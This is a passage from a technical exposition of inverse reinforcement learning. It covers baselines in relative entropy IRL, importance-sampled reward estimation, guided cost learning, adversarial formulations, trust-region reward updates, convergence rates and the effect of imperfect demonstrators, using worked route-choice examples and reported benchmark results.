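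These figures are pessimistic because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every distribution with the given range. The formula would also have been very loose in the 2011 paper's racetrack experiment, which used ten demonstrations of 40 steps and a discount factor of 0.99. At 95 percent confidence, the slack for a yes-or-no feature would be about 13, while the count cannot exceed about 33. The paper does not report the value of δ used in its experiments, so the actual slack is unclear.

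### What "optimality is not required" means

After stating the constraints, Boularias and colleagues say that the demonstrator's policy does not have to be optimal. This seems to conflict with their abstract, where they describe inverse reinforcement learning as assuming an optimal demonstrator.

It is correct as a remark about the constraints. The derivation uses no information about the demonstrator except average feature counts. The constraints cannot contradict one another, because the observed proportions of trajectories always satisfy them. The problem has a solution as long as the baseline gives those trajectories some probability. The ten trips that maximum margin planning could not reconcile without violations cause no difficulty here.

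The paper backs up the remark with a bound on the difference in return between the demonstrator and the learner. For any reward weights w, the constraints imply

|w·f_D − w·Σ P(τ) f(τ)| ≤ Σ ε_i|w_i|.

This includes the true weights, whatever they are. The f_D in the formula is the average in the sample, however. The demonstrator's long-run average may differ from it by another ε_i, so the safe limit on the difference in true return is twice as large. (The paper does use 2ε when it discusses the feature counts.)

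As with exact feature matching, the learner's suboptimality gap stays roughly the same as the demonstrator's. If the record grows to 10,000 trips in the same proportions, the slack at 95 percent confidence shrinks to about 0.024, so the model's average count must lie between about 1.48 and 1.52. More data brings the model closer to the demonstrator's usual behaviour, mistakes included, because the slack allows for sampling error, not bad judgement.

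A larger slack also does not help the learner avoid those mistakes, because it lets the model move towards the baseline, which may be worse than the demonstrator. With a uniform baseline and a slack of 0.2, the average count falls from 1.5 to 1.3.

A random environment creates another problem. The paper applies the bound to the policy extracted from P, but there may be no policy that could produce P, as the earlier gamble showed. With a uniform baseline and no slack, P matches the average payoff of 0.73 that the demonstrator earned by gambling on 27 percent of occasions. A learner that copies P's 49 percent share of gambles averages only 0.51, although the bound implies that its payoff should equal the demonstrator's. In general the bound holds only for P, though it also holds for the policy when each action has a certain outcome.

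A learner can still do better than the demonstrator by planning with the inferred reward instead of copying P. With θ = 0.83, that plan is to take A every time. If the true weight is positive, this avoids the demonstrator's mistakes, but the constraints don't guarantee that the inferred weight has the right sign.

Some common tests of success would also fail to show the improvement. Arora and Doshi prefer to compare true returns using the inverse learning error, which measures only the size of the difference. If the true weight is 1, a planner that always takes A earns 2 and the demonstrator earns 1.5, so the planner has an error of 0.5 even though it did better. The measure makes sense when the demonstrator is optimal, but when the demonstrator is imperfect, the sign of the difference matters as much as its size.

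### The same trips against four baselines

The sign of the inferred weight depends on the baseline. Let q_A, q_B and q_C be the baseline's probabilities for the three routes, and write x for exp(θ). With no slack, matching an average count of 1.5 requires

q_A x² − q_B x − 3q_C = 0.

Solving this for four baselines gives the following results. The demonstrator's trips are the same throughout.

| Baseline: A / B / C (%) | Baseline's average count | θ | Fitted model: A / B / C (%) |
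|---|---|---|---|
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 62 / 27 / 12 |
| 20 / 30 / 50 | 0.70 | 1.28 | 62 / 26 / 12 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 1.50 | 0 | 60 / 30 / 10 |
| 80 / 15 / 5 | 1.75 | −0.62 | 64 / 22 / 14 |

The second baseline represents the drivers who take C out of habit. Compared with them, the demonstrator strongly prefers fast roads, so the weight rises from 0.83 to 1.28. The third baseline behaves exactly like the demonstrator, so the weight is zero. This is because the baseline already accounts for the demonstrator's preference, not because the demonstrator is indifferent between the routes.

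The fourth baseline takes the fast route more often than the demonstrator does, so the method infers a negative weight. If fast roads really are better, this baseline is more skilled than the demonstrator, who differs from it by making mistakes more often. A planner that used only the inferred reward would always take route C and get an average count of 0, which is worse than both the demonstrator and the baseline.

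More data does not solve this problem. The demonstrator's average is 0.25 below the baseline's, so at 95 percent confidence the slack keeps the weight at zero until there are about 96 trips. With more trips, the weight becomes negative and approaches −0.62.

All four models predict nearly the same behaviour, which means that a check on predicted routes would reveal almost nothing about the reversed reward. The predictions agree because they depend on the reward and the baseline together. The formula for P can also be written as

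P(τ) ∝ exp(ln Q(τ) + θ·f(τ)),

so a baseline has the same effect as an extra reward of ln Q(τ) for each trajectory. For the fourth baseline, the totals are −1.47 for A, −2.52 for B and −3.00 for C. Route A is still the best option if the planner counts both parts. The inferred weight is a correction to the baseline, and it can mislead anyone who uses it as a complete description of what the demonstrator wants.

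The choice of baseline matters when demonstrations are imperfect. Ordinary behaviour by people who aren't pursuing the task is a reasonable baseline, because the demonstrator's departures from it are likely to reflect the task. If the baseline is a skilled policy, the comparison is between two levels of skill. Mistakes that the baseline and the demonstrator make equally often don't affect the reward, because it depends only on how the two differ.

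### Maximum entropy as a special case

Boularias and colleagues introduced relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning as a reformulation of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Snoswell and colleagues worked out when the two are the same. The methods differ only in the baseline policy's action probabilities, which the maximum entropy reference distribution leaves out.

Suppose the baseline is uniform and every state offers m actions. A trajectory with H decisions then gets an extra factor of (1/m)^H. If all trajectories have the same length, this factor is the same for all of them and cancels when Z(θ) normalises the distribution. The 2011 paper assumes a fixed length, so its method reduces to maximum entropy whenever the baseline is uniform.

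When lengths vary, a uniform baseline favours short trajectories. With four actions in every state, each extra decision divides the baseline probability by 4, which has the same effect as a reward of −ln 4, or about −1.39. If one of the features counts decisions, its weight offsets this penalty by coming out 1.39 higher under the relative entropy method, and the other weights stay the same. Without such a feature, the two methods can infer different rewards from the same trips. Readers therefore need to know which method produced a weight before interpreting it as the demonstrator's dislike of long trips.

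The number of actions can also vary from state to state, as in the earlier example of three paths and a fork. With zero reward, a uniform baseline policy gives the same 50–25–25 split as the decision-by-decision model, whereas maximum entropy gives each path a probability of one third. This split comes from an explicit choice of baseline, and a designer can instead choose a baseline that makes the three paths equally likely.

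### Changing the reference policy in simulated robots

The 2011 paper reports no experiment that varies the baseline. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, ran one on simulated robots. They use the term "reference policy", which is also the usual name for the baseline in work on language models. In their version, the baseline applies to each decision instead of to whole trajectories. If μ(a|s) is the baseline's probability for action a in state s, the soft-optimal policy is

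π(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))).

Here Q(s,a) and V(s) are the soft values from the soft Bellman equations, and β is the inverse temperature. Taking logarithms gives ln π = ln μ + β(Q − V). The method trains a diffusion policy, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into actions like the demonstrator's, and uses it to estimate the slope of ln π with respect to the action. Subtracting the slope of ln μ leaves the slope of βQ, from which the method recovers a reward. A uniform baseline has a slope of zero, so the reward has to explain all of the demonstrator's tendency to choose some actions over others, whereas any other baseline explains part of that tendency.

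Chen and colleagues compared a uniform baseline with a Gaussian one, whose mean and spread depend on the state. The Gaussian came from a neural network that they initialised before reward learning and then froze, without fitting it to the demonstrations. Both versions used the same demonstrations and training settings. The demonstrators were policies trained with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises reward plus entropy, on three standard tasks in which a simulated body swims, walks or hops. The table gives the mean return per episode, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

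| Task | Uniform baseline | Gaussian baseline | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 284.56 ± 27.64 | 208.42 ± 7.25 | 315.55 ± 1.38 |
| Walker2d | 4933.41 ± 52.79 | 4722.40 ± 230.42 | 5861.18 ± 73.99 |
| Hopper | 3413.50 ± 210.23 | 3868.04 ± 79.58 | 4098.17 ± 247.70 |

On Swimmer, the uniform version reached 90 percent of the demonstrator's return and the Gaussian version 66 percent. On Hopper, the uniform version reached 83 percent and the Gaussian version 94 percent. The difference on Walker2d is smaller than the standard deviation of the Gaussian results, so it is weak evidence either way. Chen and colleagues concluded that the baseline affects performance and that which baseline works better depends on the task.

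The Hopper result is surprising because the uniform baseline should have had an advantage on all three tasks. Soft actor-critic rewards entropy, which is the same as penalizing relative entropy to a uniform policy, apart from a constant. The uniform baseline therefore matches the objective behind the demonstrations, while the Gaussian one does not. The Gaussian baseline's better result suggests that errors elsewhere in the method, perhaps in estimating the slopes or the soft values, can matter more than having the right baseline. High returns also don't prove that an inferred reward is accurate, and for this comparison the researchers reported returns but not how closely the two inferred rewards agreed with the true one.

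Both versions took the baseline as given. Chen and colleagues point out that demonstrations cannot separate an unknown baseline from the reward without further assumptions. In the three-route example, suppose each route has its own reward, and let P_D(τ) be the demonstrator's proportions. For any baseline Q(τ) that gives every route some probability, the reward ln P_D(τ) − ln Q(τ) reproduces those proportions exactly. With a uniform baseline, the rewards for A, B and C are 0.59, −0.11 and −1.20. With the 80/15/5 baseline they are −0.29, 0.69 and 0.69, which makes A the worst route. Both explanations fit the trips perfectly, so choosing between them requires evidence about the baseline itself, such as the routes the same driver takes when the choice has no consequences.

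## Estimating the reward by sampling, without a model of the environment

With three routes, the model's average feature count takes one line of arithmetic. A robot arm has far too many possible trajectories to list, and the two-pass calculation of the maximum entropy method needs the transition probabilities, which nobody knows exactly for a real arm. To maximise the dual function g, the learner needs its slope for each feature i:

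f_D,i − Σ P(τ) f_i(τ) − α_i ε_i,

where α_i is 1 if θ_i is zero or positive and −1 if it is negative. The first term comes from the demonstrations and the last from the slack. Only the middle term depends on the environment. Boularias and colleagues estimate it by letting a policy act in the environment and reweighting the trajectories that result.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution using samples from another. If an outcome is three times as likely under the first distribution as under the second, each sampled occurrence of it counts three times.

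To find the right weights, Boularias and colleagues split the baseline's trajectory distribution into two factors, Q(τ) = D(τ)U(τ). D(τ) is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the transition probabilities along τ, and U(τ) is the product of the baseline's action probabilities. Let S(τ) be the same product for the policy that collects the samples. That policy produces τ with probability D(τ)S(τ), so the weight of a sample, apart from the constant Z, is

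w(τ) = D(τ)U(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / (D(τ)S(τ)) = (U(τ)/S(τ)) exp(θ·f(τ)).

The unknown factor D(τ) cancels. The learner does not have to know how often the agent slips on ice because slips already turn up in the samples at their natural rate. Z is unknown too, but the average weight of the samples estimates it. This gives

Σ P(τ) f_i(τ) ≈ Σ w(τ) f_i(τ) / Σ w(τ),

where the sums on the right run over the sampled trajectories only.

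Suppose the baseline for the three routes is uniform, θ is 0.83, and the sampling policy takes A on 20 percent of trips, B on 30 percent and C on 50 percent. Ten sampled trips in those proportions have an average count of 0.7. Each trip by A has a weight of 8.84, each trip by B 2.56 and each trip by C 0.67. The two trips by A have 62 percent of the total weight, the three by B 27 percent and the five by C 12 percent. The weighted average count is 1.5, which agrees with the exact calculation.

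When the sampling policy is the baseline, the first factor is 1 and the weight is exp(θ·f(τ)). Snoswell and colleagues point out that setting U(τ) to 1 turns the formula into an estimator for the original maximum entropy model. Both versions still treat chance outcomes as choices, since they give a win and a loss in the earlier gamble very different weights.

### When a few samples carry all the weight

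The ratio U(τ)/S(τ) is a product with one factor per step, so small differences between the baseline and the sampling policy compound. Suppose the baseline chooses between two actions with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent at every step, while the sampling policy chooses each with a probability of 50 percent. A trajectory that always takes the first action has a factor of 1.2 at each step. Over 40 steps, the length of the racetrack demonstrations in the 2011 paper, the product is about 1,470.

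Such an extreme trajectory is rare, and the loss of accuracy in this example is moderate. A standard rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the number of samples by the average squared ratio. Here that average is 1.04⁴⁰, or about 4.8, so 1,000 sampled trajectories have an effective sample size of about 210. If the baseline's probabilities are 80 and 20 percent, the average is 1.36⁴⁰, or about 220,000, and the effective sample size falls below one.

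The reward factor can be just as uneven. If θ·f(τ) is 10 higher for one trajectory than for another, its weight is about 22,000 times as large. If one sample in 1,000 exceeds the rest by this much, it takes about 96 percent of the total weight. The estimated average then mostly reflects that trajectory's feature counts, and a new batch of samples could give a very different estimate.

Trajectories missing from the sample cause another kind of error, because the estimated average always lies between the smallest and largest counts in the sample. If no sampled trip uses route A, the estimate cannot exceed 1, while the target is 1.5. Without slack, the slope therefore never falls below 0.5, and the learner keeps raising θ without limit.

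The ideal sampling distribution is P, because all the weights are then equal. But P depends on the reward, which the learner is still estimating.

### Racetrack, gridworld and ball-in-a-cup

Boularias and colleagues tested the estimator on three simulated problems. The first was a racetrack with 5,100 states, each giving the car's position and velocity. Attempts to accelerate or brake worked 90 percent of the time at low speed and 20 percent at high speed. The true reward was 5 for reaching the finish line and −1 for each attempt to leave the track. The learner had one feature for each of these events and one that was always 1. With feature weights of the true size, ten fewer attempts to leave the track raise a trajectory's score by almost 10, so the uneven weights described above could realistically occur.

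The learner had ten demonstrations, plus trajectories from a policy that chose actions uniformly at random. The main comparison was with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which used random trajectories to estimate the transition probabilities. The researchers used the true transition probabilities to compute the best policy for each learned reward, so that the choice of planning algorithm would not affect the results. Both entropy methods came close to the demonstrator's performance, though the maximum entropy method was given a list of the possible next states and only had to estimate the chance of success. A version of maximum margin planning that used reinforcement learning in place of a model did worse. A simple classifier that copied the demonstrator's actions in nearby states needed about 100 demonstrations to do well.

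The second problem was a 50×50 grid with a reward of 1 at a goal in one corner and penalties of −1 scattered over about a third of the other squares. Moves failed 30 percent of the time. The relative entropy method learned a reward similar to the true one from ten demonstrations and only ten random trajectories. The maximum entropy method did not learn the reward at the goal, and its policies received an average reward of zero. Boularias and colleagues attributed this failure to the estimated transition model, which was inaccurate because trajectories started all over the grid. The result therefore supports sampling over planning with a poor model, but provides little evidence about relative entropy as a principle.

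Surprisingly, ten random trajectories were enough on a grid of 2,500 squares, probably because random movement rarely reaches the goal. The demonstrations would then reach the goal much more often than the samples, which would push the goal's weight up even if the estimated average is crude. But with so few samples reaching the goal, it would be hard to learn how large that weight should be.

The third problem was ball-in-a-cup, a game in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. The researchers recorded 17 human movements and used ten successful ones as demonstrations. They measured 29 features, such as the distance between ball and cup, in each of ten time windows, giving 290 in total. After 1,000 sampled trajectories, policies trained on the learned reward caught the ball every time across three runs. The model-free version of maximum margin planning needed more samples.

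This test was easier than it might seem from the size of the problem. One of the features recorded whether the ball was in the cup, which was also the measure of success. Because a full search was infeasible, each policy started from one of the other seven human movements, altered slightly so that the ball just missed the cup.

None of the three experiments varied the demonstrator's skill, so they did not test the paper's remark that the demonstrator does not have to be optimal. The paper also does not state which baseline it used. If the baseline was uniform, like the sampling policy on the racetrack, the ratio U(τ)/S(τ) was always 1 in the racetrack experiment, so that experiment did not test the variance this ratio can add.

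### Moving the sampling policy towards the reward

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the fixed sampling policy with one that improves as the reward changes. They kept the maximum entropy model but represented the reward with a neural network that reads the robot's state directly, which avoids the need for hand-designed features. (They write in terms of a cost, which is the negative of a reward.) Each round has three steps:

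1. The robot runs its current controller a few times, and the new trajectories join a pool with all the earlier ones.
2. The learner updates the reward using the demonstrations and the weighted pool.
3. The controller improves by one step under the new reward plus an entropy bonus, with a limit on how much it may change.

With the entropy bonus, the controller moves towards the model's distribution, which is the ideal one to sample from. The pool mixes trajectories from many controllers, so the probability in the denominator of each weight is the average over all of them.

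Finn, Levine and Abbeel also add the demonstrations to the pool when working with small batches. They found that the objective often became unbounded without the demonstrations, much as θ does when the samples leave out route A. Each demonstration needs a sampling probability, which is unknown for a human, so they estimate it by fitting a normal distribution to the demonstrations.

Some earlier methods had left out the importance weights to keep the variance down. Finn, Levine and Abbeel tested the effect of this on a simulated moving mass for which they knew the true distribution of trajectories. When they estimated the weights for the demonstrations, the relative entropy of the learned distribution to the true one, summed over 100 time steps, was 273. It was 231 when they supplied the true weights. Leaving out all the weights gave roughly the right average trajectory but far too much spread,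 while leaving out the entropy bonus gave no spread.

The main comparison with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning used a real robot on two tasks, putting a plate into a slot of a dish rack and pouring almonds into a cup. People demonstrated the tasks by moving the arm by hand. Both methods used the same kind of reward network and started with a controller that roughly followed the average demonstration, but the relative entropy method drew all its samples from that starting controller. The plate task succeeded if the plate went into the right slot and nothing broke. For pouring, the score was the percentage of almonds that landed in the cup.

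| Task and reward model | Relative entropy | Guided cost learning, controller trained with the reward | Guided cost learning, new controller trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, simpler model without a hidden layer | 0% | 0% | not reported |

The two methods used similar numbers of samples to learn the reward, between 75 and 150 for each task or cup position. In simulated tasks, more samples generally did not help the older methods, because the extra samples came from the same poorly placed distribution.

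The last column is the fairest comparison of the rewards themselves, since the relative entropy method also had to train its controller on a finished reward. In that column, the advantage on pouring shrinks from 84.7 percent against 10 percent to 34 percent against 10 percent. Finn, Levine and Abbeel acknowledge that for complex movements the learned reward explains the demonstrations only locally, and they suggest keeping the controller and discarding the reward. That works well for the pouring task, but it gives up the ability to reuse the reward in new situations.

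The study did not vary the demonstrators' skill either. One of its training penalties pushes the learned cost to fall steadily throughout each demonstration, which assumes a competent demonstrator. When a person hesitates or has to retry a grasp, the penalty still pushes the cost down, as if the person were making progress.

### Samples as negative examples

Later the same year, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) showed in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that guided cost learning is equivalent to a form of adversarial training. In adversarial training, a discriminator learns to tell real examples from those produced by a generator, while the generator learns to fool it. Here the real examples are the demonstrations, and the generator is the sampling policy.

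Leave out the transition probabilities, which cancel as before. Let q(τ) be the generator's probability for a trajectory and m(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ))/Z the model's. The discriminator's estimate of the chance that τ is a demonstration takes the form

d(τ) = m(τ) / (m(τ) + q(τ)).

Training the discriminator changes θ so that d(τ) rises for demonstrations and falls for samples. For a linear reward with Z held fixed, the direction of the change is

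(average of (1 − d)f over the demonstrations) − (average of d·f over the samples).

Pooling the demonstrations and samples in equal numbers turns the expression into f_D minus the pooled average of 2d·f, where 2d(τ) = m(τ) / (½m(τ) + ½q(τ)). This ratio is an importance weight. Its numerator is the model's probability of τ, and its denominator estimates how likely τ is to appear in the pool, using m in place of the unknown distribution of the demonstrations. The discriminator's update is therefore the usual one, observed feature counts minus an estimate of the model's expected counts.

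Since d cannot exceed 1, no weight can exceed 2, whereas the earlier weights could differ by a factor of 22,000. But the estimate is biased as long as m describes the demonstrations poorly. The bias does no harm once the generator matches the model, because d is then ½ for every trajectory and the update is exactly half the true slope, which points in the right direction. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives a similar result for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a step-by-step variant that aims to separate the reward from shaping. That method's update equals the maximum causal entropy slope if the sampling policy matches the current reward.

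The reward can be recovered only because the formula for d includes q(τ). Generative adversarial imitation learning, another method from 2016, does not restrict the form of its discriminator. When its policy matches the demonstrations, the best discriminator outputs ½ for every input, which contains no information about preferences. Finn, Christiano and colleagues note that users of that method discard the discriminator and keep the policy.

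In adversarial training, the discriminator learns to give the learner's samples low scores because they are not demonstrations, whatever their quality. Suppose the learner discovers that route A is best and takes it on every trip, while the demonstrator takes it on only 60 percent of trips. An unrestricted discriminator would give a trip by A a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 1), or 37.5 percent, of being a demonstration, and a trip by B or C a probability of 100 percent. Training then pushes the learner away from A and towards the demonstrator's mistakes. More accurate sampling does not help, because this is how the method makes the learner's features match the demonstrator's.

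Good samples can hinder learning even when the demonstrations are also good. In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) studied agents in BabyAI, a simulated world where agents follow instructions. As the agent improves, more of its episodes succeed, but the discriminator still trains on them as negative examples. They found that these false negatives significantly hindered learning and proposed a way to reduce the effect. The problem is worse with an imperfect demonstrator, because a sample can then be better than the demonstrations, and the discriminator can use that difference to recognise it.

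### Limiting how far the reward can move

Sampling from the current policy works well only if the policy adapts as the reward changes. After a large change in the reward, the learner's samples come from a policy that suited the old reward. *Guided Cost Learning* limits how much the controller changes. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) instead limits how much the reward changes.

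Their objective ℓ(θ) is the average log-probability of the demonstrator's actions under the soft-optimal policy for the reward. It equals the demonstrator's expected return minus the soft value V of the starting state. Evaluating ℓ at a new θ would require solving for a new soft-optimal policy, so they use an approximation that scores the old policy under the new reward. They prove that

ℓ(new θ) ≥ approximation(new θ) − C × (largest change in the reward of any state and action).

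When the reward does not change, the right-hand side equals the current ℓ. Maximising the right-hand side over θ therefore cannot lower ℓ, provided the learner always computes the soft-optimal policy exactly. Chen, Zou and colleagues describe this as the first formal guarantee of stability for inverse reinforcement learning.

The bound is too loose to justify changing the reward. If no reward changes by more than ε, the demonstrator's return and the old policy's return each change by at most ε/(1 − γ), so the approximation can rise by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). On CartPole, a pole-balancing task with two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, this is 20ε. But C is about 111,374, so the penalty is thousands of times larger than any possible gain, and the bound is highest when the reward stays as it is. The bound peaks at the current reward for every discount factor and number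 of actions, because C is always larger than 2/(1 − γ). Chen, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen but leave the case aside.

The practical algorithm, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization, replaces C with a coefficient that rises when the reward has changed by more than a target amount and falls when it has changed by less. It also updates the policy only approximately, so the guarantee no longer applies. On CartPole, the final return was 313.6 with the adjustable coefficient and 19.1 with the theoretical value.

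The researchers then compared the algorithm with 12 others on nine simulated tasks. The learner had ten demonstrated trajectories for the pen task, in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, and one for each of the other tasks. The table shows average returns over five runs.

| Task | Demonstrator | Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5926.2 | 5967.2 | 5382.5 |
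| Humanoid | 5501.0 | 5954.9 | 5573.4 |
| Walker2d | 5524.5 | 5643.7 | 4794.7 |
| Hopper | 3632.8 | 3362.0 | 3535.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 12266.1 | 12587.4 | 11873.2 |
| AntMaze, small | 35.6 | 25.7 | 11.9 |
| AntMaze, medium | 26.9 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| AntMaze, large | 11.5 | 8.8 | 3.4 |
| Pen | 1062.5 | 254.0 | 44.1 |

The new algorithm did best on eight of the nine tasks. It beat maximum likelihood inverse reinforcement learning on all nine, though by only 46 points on Hopper. This comparison is the most informative because both algorithms have the same objective and alternate between small policy and reward updates, but only the new one limits the change in the reward. The result is good evidence that this limit helps in practice, even though the theory does not explain why. The new algorithm did not solve the harder tasks, earning only 35 percent of the demonstrator's return in the medium maze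 and 24 percent on the pen task.

On four tasks, the learner's average return was 1 to 8 percent higher than the demonstrator's. This is not evidence that the method corrects mistakes, because the demonstrators were highly trained policies and the comparison does not include how much returns varied between runs. As in the earlier studies, the researchers did not vary the demonstrator's skill. They also trained the algorithm on videos of meerkats in a zoo, and it was more accurate than the other methods at reproducing how often the animals visited each part of the enclosure. This tested only the predicted behaviour, since a meerkat's true reward is unknown.

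*Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee that allows the reward to change. Its algorithm also alternates single updates of policy and reward, and it keeps the reward updates small enough for the policy to keep up. On the order of 1/ε² samples are enough to find a reward under which the demonstrator is within ε of optimal, so halving ε takes four times as many samples. Making the learned policy ε-close to the demonstrator's takes on the order of 1/ε⁴. Both results require a simulator that can start from any state and action, and a physical robot can't be started that way.

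Optimality in this guarantee is measured with the entropy bonus included, so a demonstrator who makes random mistakes at the rate assumed in the model still counts as optimal. If no reward in the chosen class makes the demonstrator optimal in this sense, the smallest remaining gap is added to ε, and more sampling does not reduce it.

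## Random and systematic errors in the demonstrations

Like the guarantee of Renard and colleagues, all the entropy methods assume a particular pattern of random mistakes. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) call a rule that gives the demonstrator's policy under any reward a "behavioural model", and they list the three most common ones. Under optimality, the demonstrator always picks a best action. Boltzmann rationality is the decision-by-decision model from the taxi study with an explicit inverse temperature β. It makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ*), where Q* is the best return available after that action. Maximum causal entropy replaces Q* with soft values, which account for noise in the demonstrator's later choices too.

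In both noisy models, an action worth Δ less than the best one is exp(−βΔ) times as likely. With β = 1, a mistake is 37 percent as likely as the best action if it is worth 1 less, 14 percent if it is worth 2 less, and 0.7 percent if it is worth 5 less.

### Averaging out random mistakes

If mistakes follow this pattern, the best action in each state is also the most likely one, so a learner that plans with the fitted reward can outperform the demonstrator. In the three-route example, it does so by taking route A on every trip.

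With only one choice per trip, copying the most frequent route would work as well as using the reward. The reward is more useful when a trip involves many choices. Suppose a trip has 20 junctions, each with a better and a worse road, and the demonstrator takes the better road 80 percent of the time. Only about 1.2 percent of trips are then free of mistakes, so a record of 50 trips may well contain no perfect trip. But about 800 of the 1,000 choices in that record are right. If one feature marks the better roads, its fitted weight is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and a planner using it takes the better road at all 20 junctions, compared with an average of 16 for the demonstrator.

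Random mistakes still slow learning. A demonstrator whose true weight is only 0.15 takes routes A, B and C on about 38, 33 and 28 percent of trips. After ten trips, the average count has about a 28 percent chance of being below 1, which would give the inferred weight the wrong sign. That chance falls to about 10 percent after 100 trips and to less than 1 percent after 400.

### The inverse temperature and the size of the reward

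The fitted weight of 0.83 is the product βθ, where θ now stands for the demonstrator's weight alone. A demonstrator with β = 10 and θ = 0.083 cares little about fast roads but chooses carefully, while one with β = 0.1 and θ = 8.3 cares a great deal about them but chooses carelessly. The first is as likely as the second to take each of the three routes, so we cannot tell them apart however many trips we observe.

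This doesn't matter to a planner that uses only the inferred reward, but it matters when the planner has to weigh that reward against something in fixed units. Suppose route A introduces a toll that reduces the reward by 1. The route's two fast stretches are worth 0.17 to the careful demonstrator, who should now avoid the route, and 16.6 to the careless one, who should pay the toll. The product is also a problem when demonstrators have different temperatures, and some later methods estimate a temperature for each demonstrator.

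The data also do not determine the sign of β. A demonstrator with β = −1 and θ = −0.83, who dislikes fast roads but tends to choose the worse option, takes the same routes as one with β = 1 and θ = 0.83. The usual models exclude this case by assuming that β is positive.

### A habit that looks like a preference

A demonstrator might instead take route B on 80 percent of trips out of habit, and A and C on 10 percent each. The average feature count is then 0.1 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1, the same as for random choice. The fitted weight on the single feature is therefore zero, and the model predicts that each route gets a third of the trips.

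In this case the poor prediction at least shows that something is wrong. A designer might respond by giving each route its own feature. The model can then match the demonstrator's proportions exactly, with a reward for B that is ln 8, or about 2.08, higher than the rewards for A and C. The predictions are now perfect, but the habitual route has the highest reward. A planner with this reward takes B every time, even if the demonstrator would be better off on fast roads. If B closes, the planner has no basis for choosing between A and C, because their rewards are equal.

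More data makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. The standard error of the difference between the rewards for B and A falls from about 0.34 after 100 trips to 0.03 after 10,000, but the estimate stays close to 2.08. The single feature is not a safe alternative, because a tiny imbalance between A and C can determine which one the planner chooses every time. If the shares of A and C were 11 and 9 percent, the weight would be about 0.03 and the planner would always take A, whereas reversing the shares would make it always take C.

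The averages in the entropy methods cancel random slips, but they preserve anything the demonstrator does consistently.

### How fast the estimate converges, and to what

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a precise account of what happens as demonstrations accumulate. It studies min-max inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward under which the demonstrator falls least short of the best achievable sum of return and entropy bonus. For a single trajectory, the shortfall is V(start) minus the return, where V is the soft value. Maximum likelihood instead looks for the reward that makes the demonstrator's actions most probable. The paper's central identity connects the two. With an entropy weight of 1 and a fixed starting state,

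−Σ ln π(a|s) = V(start) − return(τ) + Σ (V(next state) − expected V(next state)).

The last sum measures luck. It is positive when the environment's responses were better than the demonstrator could expect, and it averages zero in the long run, so the two methods agree given unlimited data. They also agree on any finite sample if each action has only one possible outcome, because the sum is then zero.

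The earlier choice between a safe payoff of 1 and a gamble with even odds of 3 or −3 shows the effect on a finite sample. With a payoff weight of 1, V(start) is about 1.31. A demonstrator who gambles and wins has a shortfall of 1.31 − 3 = −1.69, and one who gambles and loses has a shortfall of 4.31. Adding the luck of 3 or −3 gives 1.31 in both cases, which is the negative log-probability of choosing the gamble, −ln 0.27. The maximum-likelihood loss depends only on the choice, while the min-max loss also depends on how the gamble turned out.

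In random environments, the min-max problem is convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck at a false solution, while maximum likelihood over rewards may not be convex. But luck makes the min-max estimate noisier. The paper measures this with an effective dimension d*, which for one feature is the variance of the demonstrator's feature count divided by the curvature of the loss. In the gamble these are about 2.62 and 0.197, so d* is about 13, compared with 1 for maximum likelihood. In large samples, the min-max method would need about 13 times as many demonstrations for the same accuracy. The paper leaves open whether any method is both statistically optimal and computationally practical in random environments.

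The main theorem covers linear rewards with bounded features and weights, and assumes that no two sets of weights produce the same behaviour. Once the number of trajectories n is large enough, the squared error in the weights and the excess relative entropy both shrink in proportion to d*/n. Earlier bounds on the excess shrank only in proportion to 1/√n. Cutting the excess to a tenth therefore takes about ten times as many demonstrations, instead of 100 times as many. The paper also proves that no estimator can improve on the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors when the model is correct and each action has only one possible outcome.

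The error in this theorem is the distance from the best-fitting weights, which need not be the demonstrator's true weights. When no reward in the class explains the demonstrator, the estimate converges to the weights whose soft-optimal trajectory distribution has the smallest relative entropy from the demonstrator's. For the habitual driver, with the single feature, the best-fitting weight is zero, and the demonstrator's distribution remains at a relative entropy of 0.46 from the model's. The effective dimension d* is 0.3, so after 100 trips the expected excess from limited data is about 0.3/200 = 0.0015. More trips can reduce only this excess, which is already about 300 times smaller than the 0.46 that would remain. The driver's consistency speeds up convergence to the uninformative weight, since d* would be 1 if the model were correct.

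### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

A learner could try to infer the habit along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They describe a person with a reward and a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases, and the learner observes only the resulting policy.

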